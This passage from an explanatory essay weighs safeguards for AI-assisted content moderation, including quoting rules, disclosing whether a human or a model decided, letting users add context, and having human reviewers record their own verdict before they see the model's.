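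Neumann and colleagues argue this without reporting an experiment, so we don't know how often it happens. Writing for a model could also help a community, which might have to spell out exceptions that its volunteers had been applying inconsistently. But their main conclusion is that even with good prompts, a model should only assist the people who can take responsibility for a decision, because it can't do so itself.

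### Which safeguards are worth having?

Of the designs discussed here, only presenting alternatives instead of a single recommendation has experimental evidence that it makes people less likely to follow a model's wrong advice. The four other safeguards are sensible proposals, but the evidence for them is indirect.

A removal message could quote the rule and the words in the post that broke it. If the courteous message had included all of Rule 2, Dana would have seen the exception. Ordinary software could copy the rule from the rulebook and check that the quoted words appear in the post, so the model couldn't misquote either. Quotations would make a reason easier to check but wouldn't show that it was faithful. The experiments on specific reasons and highlighted words are the nearest evidence, but neither tested whether quotations help post authors notice a wrong reason.

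The platform could also disclose whether a person or a model made the decision, and which wrote the explanation. For example, it could tell Dana that a volunteer removed her post and that a language model generated the message without access to the volunteer's reasons. She would then know that the stated reason was a guess. Past experiments that named a human or an algorithm as the moderator measured fairness and trust, but this disclosure is meant to help users judge how far to rely on the message.

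Letting users add context would help most when the post alone doesn't settle the case. For example, somebody has to ask whether William is a football fan. Dana could explain that she was quoting the man at the bus stop, and a reviewer could check that against the rest of her post. But the loan study didn't test whether this added context leads to better decisions, and some users will lie.

Human review has the strongest legal backing, and people who appeal usually ask for it. But a reviewer who sees the model's recommendation first may repeat its mistake, as many people did in the study by Sekwenz and colleagues. The platform could ask reviewers to read the post, the rules and the appeal, and record their own verdict before they see the model's. This would take more work, and a large volunteer-run community might not manage it for every appeal.

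The reviewer also needs the power to restore the post and should have to answer what the user wrote. If the reviewer accepts Dana's point about quotation but keeps the post down under Rule 4, the platform should send her the new reason and let her respond to it.
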